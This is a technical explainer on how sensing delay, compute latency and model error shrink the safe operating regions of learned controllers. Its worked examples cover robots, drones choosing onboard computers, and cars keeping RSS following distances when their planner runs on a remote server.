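# Estimating safe operating regions for learned controllers under sensing delay and varying compute

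## What a safe set is, and how delay and model error shrink it

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands, and the readings are always a little old. If a robot moves at 2 m/s and its controller uses data 200 ms old, the robot may be 0.4 m away from the position in those data. With a faster camera and computer, the data might be only 50 ms old, and the possible error would fall to 0.1 m. A controller that avoids walls on one machine can therefore hit them on another, even with the same code.

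A safe operating region is the set of positions and speeds from which a machine can still avoid harm, given its sensors, its computer and what engineers know of its physics. This region is hardest to estimate for a learned controller, which is a control rule produced by training, usually a neural network. Engineers estimate it with a method from robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with imperfect models.

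### The constraint set and the safe set

The state of a system is a list of numbers that suffices to predict how it will move. For a car heading straight at a wall, distance and speed will do. The dynamics are the rule that turns the present state into the next one. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write them as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)),

where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the command and d(k) is a disturbance from a bounded set D. The disturbance stands for wind, worn motors and every other way in which the real machine departs from its model.

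The constraint set contains the states in which the system has not yet failed, which for the car means every state with some distance left. The safe set contains the states from which some allowed control keeps the system in the constraint set forever, under any disturbances in D. Usage varies, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls the constraint set the "safe set".

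A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 25 m to stop. Suppose it is 15 m from a wall, in a lane with no room to swerve. It hasn't hit anything yet, so its state is in the constraint set. But even if it brakes fully from that instant, it will hit the wall at almost 13 m/s, so its state is outside the safe set.

A system can be at rest and within its constraints and still be unsafe. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) uses the example of an inverted pendulum, a 2 kg mass on top of a 1 m rod, which must stay within 0.3 radians of upright. Its motor can exert at most 3 N·m of torque. Gravity exerts more than that once the lean passes about 0.15 radians, so a pendulum at rest at 0.2 radians satisfies the constraint but will break it whatever the motor does.

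For most real machines, nobody can compute the safe set exactly. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets* (2016) describes the exact computation as an open problem for most types of constraint, and gives one algorithm that approximates the set from inside and another from outside. A safety estimate has to be an inner approximation. Leaving out some safe states only makes the machine more cautious than it needs to be, but if the estimate includes even a few states from which failure is unavoidable, a controller that respects it can still steer into one of them. An outer approximation can instead be used to rule out states, since every state outside it is certainly unsafe.

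It is easy to find an inner approximation but hard to find a large one. Hsu and colleagues point out that, among fixed obstacles, the set of all collision-free positions at rest qualifies, but a robot confined to it would never move. For the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues first construct a set from a standard linear controller, and it covers only a small part of the constraint set.

### A set of models in place of one

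The 25 m figure assumes that the car brakes at exactly 8 m/s². Robust control replaces this single model with a set of models and requires safety under all of them. If braking could be anywhere from 6 to 8 m/s², depending on the tyres and road, the car needs 33 m, because the true value may be 6. Adding models to the set only adds conditions that a state must meet, so allowing for greater model mismatch can shrink the safe set but never enlarge it.

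Control theorists began to account for model error after some failures. In the early 1970s, optimal control assumed that a single model was accurate enough. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recount a design study in which an optimal controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. In 1978, John Doyle showed with a simple counterexample that the standard optimal design could leave almost no tolerance for modelling error.

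By then Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, had already worked out how to keep a state inside a prescribed region against the worst disturbances. Their calculation runs backwards from the last time step:

1. Take the region allowed at the last step, and discard every point from which some disturbance could push the state out.
2. Find all earlier states from which some command reaches what remains.
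3. Keep only those that the constraints allow at that earlier step, and repeat.

From any state left in the set at the first step, the controller can keep the system in the region under any sequence of disturbances. From any other starting state, some sequence of disturbances forces the system out of the region regardless of what the controller does. These other states form the backward reachable tube, or unsafe tube.

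A worst-case bound of this kind involves no probabilities. The alternative is a probabilistic guarantee, which limits the chance of failure to a small number. Hsu and colleagues consider that adequate for a robot vacuum cleaner but a poor fit for cars, where rare events may be the ones that matter and a design with good statistics may still fail in them systematically. The weakness of a worst-case bound is that it holds only for conditions in the chosen set. On ice that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, the car needs 100 m to stop, and the 33 m calculation does not apply.

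### The parts of the delay

The latency L is the time from an observation to the moment its command takes effect. *PhyAI* (2026), which describes software for running robot control models, divides nearly all of it into five parts:

- exposure, including the readout of the sensor and the preparation of the model's inputs;
- transfer of the data between the robot's control computer and the processor that runs the model;
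- queueing, while the request waits for that processor;
- inference, the model's own computation;
- actuation, which in this scheme ends when the low-level motor controller accepts the command.

The machine's physical response adds further delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured about 15 ms from command to motion on a robot arm. (VLAs are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements.) On the same arm, image readout took 33 ms and an offset in the camera's timestamps added 18 ms, so the total delay from camera to motion was about 66 ms, excluding inference.

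Engineers tend to report inference time, which can be the smallest part of the total delay. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) reports 71 ms of latency in the feedback loop of another robot-arm system, with 62 ms from the camera and about 2 ms from inference. At 2 m/s, removing inference time entirely would save about 4 mm of motion. In cars, most of the delay can come from passing messages between programs. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a mean of 522 ms from perception to decision on a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware, including 369 ms for message passing. At 40 mph, the car travels more than 9 m in 522 ms. A worst-case bound must use the longest delay that can occur, not the mean.

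### Reaction time

Latency alone understates how long a machine may take to react. Let P be the update period, the time between two successive observations that the controller uses. Suppose a child steps into the road just after the camera has taken an image. The next image comes P later, and the command based on it takes effect L after that. The longest time from an event to the first command that takes it into account, the reaction time ρ, is therefore

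ρ = P + L.

A robot with P = 50 ms and L = 150 ms has a reaction time of 200 ms. If either quantity varies from cycle to cycle (jitter), the bound must use the largest value of each.

The same sum gives the maximum age of the data behind a command. The data are L old when the command takes effect, and the command stays in force until the next one arrives, up to P later. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024), which covers the robot software ROS 2, notes that maximum reaction time and maximum data age are also equivalent for chains of programs. It bounds both by summing the period and worst-case response time of every program in the chain. For three programs that each wake every 50 ms, the periods alone contribute 150 ms to the bound.

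The feedback loop in *Catch Me If You Can* runs at 10 Hz, so the period P is 100 ms, and ρ is 171 ms. At 2 m/s, halving P would save 10 cm of travel, while perfect inference would save 4 mm.

The formula assumes that the controller processes every observation. A processor that handles one image at a time cannot do this when inference takes longer than the sensor period. For example, if a camera produces 30 images a second, the network needs 100 ms for each, and the software queues them all, 20 images are waiting after one second. The newest will take two seconds to be processed, and the backlog keeps growing. The software therefore has to discard images and start each computation on the latest one, so inference time sets the update period. In the worst case, an event just misses one image, the next image just misses the start of a computation, and the controller reacts only after that computation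 and the following one finish. With sensor period S, inference time T and remaining delays r, the reaction time can approach S + 2T + r, which is 233 ms plus r in this example. If observations are only lost occasionally, with at most m missing in a row, ρ = (m + 1)P + L.

A controller's command rate is a poor guide to how delay affects its safe set, because the controller can send commands more often than it receives new sensor data. The endoscope controller in *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) computes 20 actions from each image in about 70 ms, or 3.5 ms per action. It sends the motors a command every 50 ms but takes in new visual information only about every 70 ms.

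If the car holds a speed of 20 m/s during a 200 ms reaction time, it travels an extra 4 m, and the distance it needs to stop grows from 33 to 37 m. If the last command before the event was to accelerate at 3 m/s², it needs more than 39 m.

Under the best possible control rule, a longer reaction time can never enlarge the safe set, because a controller with fresh data could always wait and imitate the slower one. However, a particular network trained with one delay may not do better with a shorter one. Faster code also does not always shorten the reaction time. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) describes cases in which shortening one program's execution lengthens the reaction time of a different chain on the same computer.

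### How much margin old data require

Suppose the state changes at a rate of at most M, in metres per second if position is all that matters. Data of age A then misplace it by at most M·A. Suppose also that a function h describes the constraint set, with h ≥ 0 inside it, and that h changes by at most K per unit of distance. Between the estimated state and the true one, h can differ by at most K·M·A. If the controller insists on

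h(estimated state) ≥ K·M·A,

then h ≥ 0 at the true state.

For the robot at 2 m/s, let h be the distance to the nearest wall, so K = 1. With A = 0.2 s, the rule requires an estimated distance of at least 0.4 m. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) uses the same step for sensor error. If the state estimate is wrong by at most ε, the allowed region is shrunk by K·ε. The two allowances total K(M·A + ε).

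Passing this test means only that the robot has not hit the wall yet. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 1 m to stop, so at an estimated distance of 0.5 m it passes the test but will still hit the wall. To be safe, it needs 1.4 m, which is 0.4 m for the reaction time plus 1 m for braking.

Moving obstacles raise the figure further. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) requires a robot's sensors to reach at least (t + τ)·v + 2ε, where τ is the planning time, t the duration of the whole manoeuvre, v the highest closing speed and ε the position error. If a pedestrian walks towards the same robot at 1 m/s, the closing speed is 3 m/s. With t = 1 s for braking, τ = 0.2 s and ε = 5 cm, the sensors must reach at least 3.7 m, of which the age of the data accounts for only 0.6 m.

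The remedy is to apply the margin to a function that describes the safe set instead of the constraint set. This is usually a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and whose rate of decrease the controller limits. If the inequality holds, the true state is in the safe set, so some sequence of commands can keep the system safe. M and K must now cover the whole state, including speeds. The controller still cannot tell which state within M·A of its estimate is the true one, so it needs a single command that is safe for all of them.

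### Learned controllers and safety filters

For a rule such as "brake fully at 40 m", one can check with a line of algebra whether the car stops in time. Bounding a neural network directly is much harder, because the analyst has to show that from every state in the region, and for every image the camera might deliver there, the network's command leads back into the region. Some methods can pass whole sets of inputs through a network, but they need a description of the possible inputs, and nobody can write one for camera images. Other numerical methods compute the safe set on a grid, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*), and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Tests on the road or in simulation reveal failures, but only in the situations that someone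 tried.

With a safety filter, the safety proof does not have to cover the network. The filter passes the controller's commands through unless they would take the system out of the safe set, in which case it replaces them. Hsu and colleagues find that every such filter has a monitor that checks the proposed command, a scheme for intervening, and a fallback control rule simple enough to analyse.

Model predictive shielding shows how the proof works. For the car, the fallback is full braking. In each cycle, the filter predicts what happens if the car carries out the network's command for one cycle and then brakes fully. If the car would stop before the wall, the filter passes the command. If not, the filter brakes immediately, which is sure to work because the previous cycle's check established that it would. Provided the car starts in a state from which braking works, it never loses the ability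 to stop before the wall. The argument doesn't depend on the network, so it would hold even for random commands. It does require a correct model of braking, and with model mismatch the prediction has to cover every model in the set.

The filter can be overly cautious. It checks whether the fallback would still work after a command, so it may brake where the network would have steered safely round the obstacle. Kim and colleagues regard this as a structural weakness of filters built on a fallback. One method they review, called gatekeeper, reduces this weakness by also checking plans that switch to the fallback later.

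The basic proof also assumes that the current state is known. On a real machine, the filter has its own update period and latency, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among a filter's requirements. Separate timing can help the designer, because the filter can react faster than the network. If a filter with its own distance sensor and a small processor reacts within 30 ms, the robot at 2 m/s travels 6 cm before the filter can act. The network's 200 ms delay then affects how well the robot performs its task, but not whether it hits the wall. If the filter relies on the network to locate obstacles, the safety calculation must again include the full 200 ms.

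## How fast a drone can safely fly with different computers and sensors

A drone flying towards an obstacle needs room to react and brake. Its sensor can detect obstacles only within a limited distance, so the drone must be able to stop within that distance. Its maximum safe speed therefore depends on the sensor, the computer, and the drone's weight and thrust.

### The stopping distance

Let d be the range at which the sensor detects an obstacle, a the drone's strongest braking and T its reaction time. At speed v, the drone covers vT before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking. It stops in time if

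vT + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

Multiplying by 2a gives v² + 2aTv − 2ad ≤ 0, a quadratic whose positive root is the highest safe speed:

v = a(√(T² + 2d/a) − T).

With instant reactions the speed would be √(2ad), and no computer can raise it further. A short reaction time lowers it by about aT.

Krishnan, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Roofline Model for UAVs*, built a design tool called the F-1 model on this equation, which they took from earlier work by Liu, Watterson, Tang and Kumar (2016). (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) Their example is a very agile drone with a = 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity, and d = 10 m. They set T to the time between two decisions, so a drone that makes ten decisions a second has T = 0.1 s. The formula then gives these speeds:

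| Decisions per second | T | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 9.2 m | 0.8 m | 9.2 m/s |
| 10 | 0.1 s | 2.7 m | 7.3 m | 27.0 m/s |
| 100 | 0.01 s | 0.3 m | 9.7 m | 31.1 m/s |

Increasing the decision rate from 1 to 10 per second almost triples the drone's safe speed, but increasing it from 10 to 100 adds only about 4 m/s. Going from 100 to 10,000 would add another 0.5 m/s.

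A delay lowers a drone's safe top speed more if the drone can brake hard, so fast computers help these drones most. A reaction time of 0.1 s lowers the safe top speed of this drone by 4.6 m/s. A drone with the same sensor that brakes at only 1 m/s² loses about 0.1 m/s, because it has to fly slowly anyway.

### Sensor, compute and physics limits

In the F-1 model, the sensor, the computer and the flight controller work in parallel, like stations on a production line, and the slowest of them sets the number of decisions per second. As this rate increases, the safe speed rises steeply and then levels off at a point Krishnan and colleagues call the knee. Below the knee, a drone is sensor-limited if its camera is the slowest stage and compute-limited if its computer is. Above the knee, it is physics-limited, and only more thrust or less weight will raise its safe speed. With a camera that takes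 ten images a second, the agile drone cannot safely exceed 27.0 m/s, however fast its computer is.

The choice of software can change what limits the same drone's safe speed. In the model, the knee for an AscTec Pelican, a research quadcopter, with an Nvidia TX2 computer is at 43 decisions a second. Conventional software, which builds a map and then plans a path through it, makes 1.1 decisions a second on that computer, for a calculated safe speed of 2.3 m/s. TrailNet and DroNet, two neural networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands, make 55 and 178 decisions a second. Both rates are past the knee, so DroNet's higher rate does not raise the drone's safe speed.

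The whole system can also be slow even when one chip is fast. Navion, a chip that estimates a drone's position from its camera and motion sensors, processes 172 images a second on 2 milliwatts. When Krishnan and colleagues combined its published figures with those for the mapping and planning software a drone also needs, the full cycle came to 810 ms, or 1.23 decisions a second, but the very small drone they considered needs 26 a second.

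### The weight of the computer

A faster computer usually draws more power and needs a larger heatsink. The extra weight reduces the acceleration *a* that the motors can produce, and the safe speed falls roughly in proportion to √*a*.

Krishnan and colleagues calculated the safe speed of the DJI Spark, a small camera drone, with two different computers running DroNet. The Intel NCS, which is the size of a USB stick, weighs 47 g and processes 150 images a second. The Nvidia AGX processes 230, but it weighs 280 g and needs a 162 g heatsink. Together they outweigh the drone, which Krishnan, Wan and colleagues (2021) list at 300 g in an earlier version of the paper. The calculated safe speed is lower with the AGX, and its faster processing could not have helped in any case because the camera in this example delivers only 60 images a second. If a redesign cut the AGX's power from 30 to 15 watts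 without slowing it, the heatsink would weigh only 81 g and the calculated safe speed would rise by 75%.

A backup computer also lowers the speed at which a drone can fly and still stop in time. Adding a second TX2 to the Pelican, so that the two can check each other, better protects the drone against a computer fault but lowers its calculated safe speed by a third.

Too little acceleration can also cause a safety filter to fail. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) describes a filter that searches, at every step, for the smallest change to the controller's command that keeps a quadrotor clear of obstacles. With acceleration limited to 0.5 m/s², the filter finds no admissible command at 352 instants, and the simulated drone ends up 1.4 m inside an obstacle. With a limit of 0.75 m/s², it always finds one and the drone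 stays clear. A heavier computer reduces the acceleration available to a drone, so a filter designed for a light drone may stop working when one is installed.

### Flight tests

To test the model, Krishnan and colleagues built four drones with the same frame and motors but different payloads. Each flew towards an obstacle 3 m away and had to stop before reaching it. The team flew five trials at each speed and called a speed safe only if the drone never overshot.

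| Drone | Computer | Payload | Predicted safe speed | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raspberry Pi 4 | 590 g | 2.13 m/s | 9.5% |
| C | Raspberry Pi 4, added weight | 640 g | 1.58 m/s | 5.1% |
| D | Raspberry Pi 4, more added weight | 690 g | 1.53 m/s | 6.45% |
| B | Up Squared | 800 g | 1.51 m/s | 7.2% |

Drone A always stopped in time at 1.9 m/s but overshot in two of five trials at 2 m/s. Its predicted speed is 2.13 m/s in the paper's text and 2.2 m/s in a caption. These are 12% and 16% above the observed 1.9 m/s, so the reported error of 9.5% looks slightly too small. The listed weights also add up to 1,830 g for drone B, but its four motors can lift only about 435 g each, or 1,740 g in total, so by these figures it should not have left the ground.

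The flights tested the drones' braking more than their computers. All four drones made ten decisions a second, and at 2.13 m/s a drone travels only 21 cm of the available 3 m in 0.1 s, so even a large error in the reaction time would have been hard to detect. The team also assumed that a sensor would detect the obstacle at 3 m, so the flights did not test perception.

### Using the model as a safety bound

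In all four cases the model predicted a higher speed than the drone could safely fly. Krishnan and colleagues accept this because their aim is to choose a computer, and a computer fast enough for a speed the drone never reaches will not limit the drone. But the overestimate makes the predicted speed unsafe for setting a safety margin, because a drone that flies at that speed will hit the obstacle.

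A small error in predicted safe speed can mean a proportionally larger error in stopping distance. For drone A, the predicted safe speed of 2.13 m/s corresponds to braking at 0.81 m/s², while the observed 1.9 m/s corresponds to only 0.64 m/s². With the weaker braking, a drone flying at 2.13 m/s needs about 3.7 m to stop and overshoots by 70 cm. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the error comes from shifting payloads, their straight-line approximation of the curve, and air drag, which the model leaves out. Even 1.9 m/s is only an estimate of the safe speed, because five successes in five trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level.

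The model's treatment of reaction time is a more serious problem, because it computes T from the number of decisions per second, and a system can make many decisions a second and still act on old data. Suppose the agile drone's software has ten stages that each take 20 ms and work in parallel on successive images. A new command comes out every 20 ms, so the model sets T = 0.02 s and gives a safe speed of 30.6 m/s. But each command is based on an image that is 200 ms old, so the reaction time P + L is 220 ms and the safe speed is only 22.5 m/s. At 30.6 m/s, the drone would hit the obstacle at almost 25 m/s.

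The formula can overestimate the safe speed even when no stages run in parallel. A computer that processes one image at a time, taking 100 ms for each, makes ten decisions a second. P and L are then both at least 100 ms, so the reaction time is at least 200 ms and the safe speed is at most 23.2 m/s, compared with 27.0 m/s in the table.

The stopping condition remains sound if every number in it is a worst case, including the detection range. If the agile drone's braking can drop to 40 m/s² and its sensor sometimes detects an obstacle only at 8 m, the drone can safely fly at up to 18.5 m/s with a reaction time of 200 ms.

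### Dodging without slowing down

A drone can also fly round an obstacle. *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza, 2019) studies how much latency a robot can tolerate when it keeps its forward speed while moving sideways, so that it reaches its goal as quickly as possible.

Suppose it must move sideways by a distance r, which covers its own size and the obstacle's. If it accelerates at a for half of that distance and brakes for the other half, the move takes 2√(r/a). At forward speed v it reaches the obstacle after d/v, so the latency it can tolerate is

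t = d/v − 2√(r/a).

With d = 2 m, r = 0.8 m and a = 10 m/s², the robot can tolerate a delay of 101 ms at 3 m/s but only 6 ms at 3.5 m/s. Above 3.54 m/s, it will hit the obstacle however fast it reacts.

Near that limit a better camera buys very little speed. Falanga and colleagues compared a single ordinary camera, a stereo pair and an event camera, whose pixels each report a change in brightness as soon as it happens. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, put the latencies of these cameras into the formula with the values above:

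| Camera | Latency | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Single camera | 26 ms | 3.38 m/s |
| Stereo pair | 17 ms | 3.43 m/s |
| Event camera | 7 ms | 3.49 m/s |

The sideways move takes 566 ms, so saving 19 ms raises the speed by about 3%. On a drone that could accelerate at 200 m/s², the move would take 126 ms, and the same saving would raise the speed by 14%, from 13.1 to 15.0 m/s.

A drone that stops for obstacles can sometimes fly faster than one that dodges them. Ignoring latency, the highest speed is √(2ad) for a drone that stops and d/(2√(r/a)) for one that dodges. Dodging allows a higher speed only if d is more than 8r, which is 6.4 m for r = 0.8 m. At a range of 2 m, a drone that stops can fly at up to 6.3 m/s, compared with 3.5 m/s for one that dodges.

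As a safety bound, the dodging formula has a gap of its own. It requires the drone to have moved far enough aside by the time it draws level with the obstacle, but the two can touch before that. Mandaokar and Rinner require the sideways move to be complete while the centres of the drone and the obstacle are still r apart. The drone doesn't have to brake sideways first, so the move takes √(2r/a), and the highest speed becomes

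v = (d − r)/(t + √(2r/a)) − w,

where w is the speed of an obstacle coming the other way. With a latency of 15 ms and the values above, the original formula gives 3.44 m/s. The corrected one gives 2.9 m/s for a stationary obstacle, and 1.9 m/s for one approaching at 1 m/s.

### A learned controller near the limit

In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) compared the speed of a drone flown by a neural network with a limit of this kind. They trained the network in simulation to imitate a planner with perfect knowledge of its surroundings. The network receives depth images and outputs short flight paths. In the test, a simulated quadrotor that could see 6 m ahead had to avoid a pole 1.5 m wide.

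A quadrotor has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and Loquercio and colleagues added the time needed to tilt to the formula. At the limit, the drone waits up to 66 ms for an image, processes it in 10 ms, tilts for 125 ms and moves aside for 243 ms. These add up to 445 ms, and a drone that covers 6 m in that time is flying at 13.5 m/s.

The calculation takes 10 ms on a desktop processor. On the Jetson TX2 that the real drone carries, it takes 41.6 ms, which lowers the theoretical speed limit by 0.9 m/s, to 12.6 m/s.

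The controller began to fail well below either figure. With perfect depth images, it avoided the pole in every run at up to 7 m/s but in only 60% of runs at 10 m/s. Loquercio and colleagues attribute the failures to the network's imperfect predictions, since a single wrong action at high speed can cause a crash. The formula assumes perfect decisions, so it gives roughly the speed above which no controller could avoid the pole.

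Outdoors, the real drone flew through forests and over snowy slopes without a crash at 3 and 5 m/s. It succeeded in 8 of 10 flights at 7 m/s and in 60% at 10 m/s. Both crashes at 7 m/s happened because the drone was turning quickly and obstacles came into view late. The detection range d was then much shorter than the sensor's nominal range, so a limit calculated from the nominal range did not apply.

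More recent controllers fly at similar speeds. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained one that turns event-camera data directly into commands, and the University of Zurich's research page *Event-based Vision, Event Cameras, Event Camera SLAM* reports flights through clutter at up to 9.8 m/s. Establishing a safe speed from this maximum would also require knowing how often the drone crashed.

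### Delays after the first image

A drone often needs more than one image before it can act. *EdgeFlowNet* (2024), which presents a small motion-detecting network for tiny robots, multiplies the perception time by N if the robot needs N images to trust a detection. One of the conventional planners that Loquercio and colleagues tested needs two or three images to add an obstacle to its map. Its processing time of 65 ms gives a theoretical speed limit of 12.0 m/s, but with realistic depth images it failed completely at 5 m/s and above.

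Mandaokar and Rinner measured this extra delay on a drone that detects obstacles by radar. Its Raspberry Pi computer processes each radar frame in about 14 ms. The software then typically takes another 61 ms to track the object and identify it as a threat, and the evasive move takes 330 ms. At the highest closing speed in their flights, 14.6 m/s, a ball travels 0.2 m during processing, 0.9 m during the decision and 4.8 m during the move. A faster computer could save little of that distance, whereas a longer detection range would give the drone more room to react. The drone avoided the ball in all 20 indoor flights and all 39 outdoor attempts. But the software was set to react up to 1.5 s before a predicted collision, so these flights do not show how late the drone could have reacted and still avoided the ball.

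Errors in a drone's estimate of its own position also leave it less room to avoid obstacles. Small drones often estimate their position from camera images and motion sensors, and the error grows as they fly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization matters too*, treat this drift as an obstacle that widens as the drone approaches it. Their standard drone sees 6 m ahead, accelerates sideways at 20 m/s², reacts in 10 ms and has to move aside by 47 cm. Under their condition for clearing the obstacle, it can fly at up to 24.8 m/s. (The solution printed in the paper has a minus sign where the condition gives a plus.) If the position drifts by 5 cm per metre flown, the drone has to move 28 cm further and the limit falls to 19.8 m/s. Raising the latency from 10 to 50 ms instead would lower the limit less, to 21.1 m/s. In a dense forest the drone must also straighten out before the next tree,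 which lowers the limit again. In simulations at up to 18 m/s, the speeds predicted with both effects included were within 20% of those the drone achieved.

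## How far a car must keep back when its planner runs on board or on a remote server

A drone flying towards a fixed obstacle needs room for its whole stopping distance. A car following another car can keep closer, because the car in front also travels some distance before it stops. The safe gap depends on how hard each car brakes and how long the rear car takes to react. A car can save computing power and energy by letting a remote server plan its path, but it then takes longer to react and has to keep further back.

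### The following-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules backed by a mathematical proof. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua devised it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They accept that no car can rule out every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. RSS therefore protects only against what other drivers might reasonably do.

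For one car behind another in the same lane, the worst reasonable case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time ρ, and then brakes only gently until it stops. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is its gentle braking rate, and B is the front car's hard braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by the end of that time, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, any gap is enough.

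The states with a gap of at least d form an inner approximation of the safe set, because the rear car may be able to brake harder than b. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate by at most a for a time ρ, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped. By the definition of d, it cannot hit the front car during this episode. The next episode also starts from a sufficient gap, so the same argument proves safety for the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the rule formally, both for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other.

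The proof for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), like the one for a safety filter, covers a learned planner. In traffic, the car applies the following-distance rule to each of the other cars separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too small.

The assumed braking rates have a large effect on d. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the rear car can guarantee braking at b = 4 m/s², and the front car might brake at up to B = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 50 m to stop and the front car 25 m, so the gap must be 25 m even if the rear car reacts instantly. If the rear car can guarantee 6 m/s², 8.3 m is enough. If b stays at 4 m/s² but the front car might brake at 10 m/s², the gap must be 30 m.

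Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high B, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front, would make a car treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, so traffic could not flow normally. But if a front car brakes harder than B, the safety proof fails. They want regulators to set the values.

### Measuring the reaction time

In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) applied the rule to a research car at Ulm University. The car's trajectory planner, the program that works out its path and speed, can run on board or on a nearby server that the car reaches over 5G. To use the server, the car sends its own state, its intended route and the positions of surrounding vehicles.

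The car's programs depend on one another so heavily that the team could not measure the reaction time while the car was driving. Instead, they made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed its reaction. Over 500 simulated runs, the 0.99 quantile of the reaction time, within which 99% of the reactions fell, was 0.319 s with the planner on board and 0.450 s with the planner on the server.

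With the speeds and braking values above and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the rule then gives:

- on board, 6.5 m while reacting plus 53.2 m of braking, minus the front car's 25 m, which makes 34.7 m;
- on the server, 9.2 m while reacting plus 54.6 m of braking, minus 25 m, which makes 38.8 m.

The car must keep back 4.1 m farther when its planner runs on the server than when it runs on board. At a steady 20 m/s, the car would travel 2.6 m in the additional 131 ms. Most of the rest is needed because the car may accelerate for longer and then have to brake from a higher speed.

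### The guarded state

A simple system would return to on-board planning as soon as the gap fell below 38.8 m. Dehler and colleagues let the server continue a little longer, because the on-board planner needs only 34.7 m once it is running. Their algorithm works like this:

1. While the car plans on board, it checks the gap to every other vehicle using the on-board reaction time. If any gap is too small, the car brakes and does not use the server. Otherwise it may hand over.
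2. While the server plans, the car checks the gaps using the server's reaction time. If they are all large enough, the server continues.
3. If a gap is too small, the car checks it again using the on-board reaction time plus the time needed to switch back. If it passes, the situation is "guarded": the server continues, but the car prepares its on-board planner.
4. If the gap fails this check too, the car switches to the on-board planner and brakes.

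To prepare, the car starts its on-board planner at a low update rate, with its settings already adjusted for braking. This shortens the average switching time from 96 to 54 ms. The required gaps at 20 m/s are then:

| Planner | Reaction time | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| On board | 0.319 s | 34.7 m |
| Server, with a prepared switch to on-board planning | 0.373 s | 36.4 m |
| Server, with an unprepared switch | 0.415 s | 37.7 m |
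| Server, without switching | 0.450 s | 38.8 m |

The situation is guarded when the gap is between 36.4 and 38.8 m.

The scheme is a safety filter whose monitor and fallback both run on board. If the server takes longer than 0.450 s, the car can still switch back in time, provided the on-board check works and its figures are right. An error in the on-board reaction time or the switching time is more serious than a slow server.

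The 54 ms switching time is one weak point because it is an average from three scenarios with ten switches each, not the longest switch. It also applies only when the car has had time to prepare. If another vehicle pulls in and the situation turns from safe to dangerous at once, the switch takes about 96 ms, and at 20 m/s the car needs 1.3 m more distance than the check allowed for.

A similar problem can occur when a car first hands over to a server. The algorithm checks only the on-board reaction time, so a car 35 m behind another may hand over to a planner that needs 38.8 m. At the next check the car has to switch back, with less room than the switch requires. After a failed check, the algorithm uses the server's reaction time for later handovers.

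### Simulations and road drives

Dehler and colleagues simulated four scenarios on two-lane roads and two at intersections, ten times for each method. They compared the new method with two of their earlier systems. One uses the server wherever it is available, and the other also checks the data that the server returns. The new method used the server for less time than the first system, and in most scenarios for less time than the second, but the car also spent far less time using the server in situations that RSS classifies as dangerous.

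The new method uses RSS to decide when to switch, so it was likely to score well on a measure based on RSS. Comparing collisions or smallest gaps would be a more independent test. The simulations show that the car usually has time to prepare: the guarded state lasted 15.5 time steps on average before the situation became dangerous, or about 1.5 s at ten steps a second.

The team then made eight drives on public roads in Ulm, in which a second car deliberately created critical situations. Seven times the situation became guarded and then safe again, so the car avoided an unnecessary switch. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous, and the car switched with its on-board planner already prepared. Four times it went directly from safe to dangerous.

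On the road, Dehler and colleagues set the reaction times to 0.789 s on board and 0.87 s with the server. Both include an extra 0.3 s that they added to make critical situations easier to produce. At 20 m/s, the required gaps are 49.6 m and 52.2 m. Because of the added time, the car switched and braked at gaps that its real reaction time would have allowed. The drives show that the switching works on a real car, which is all the team claims for them, but not whether the car would stop in time with gaps calculated from its real reaction time.

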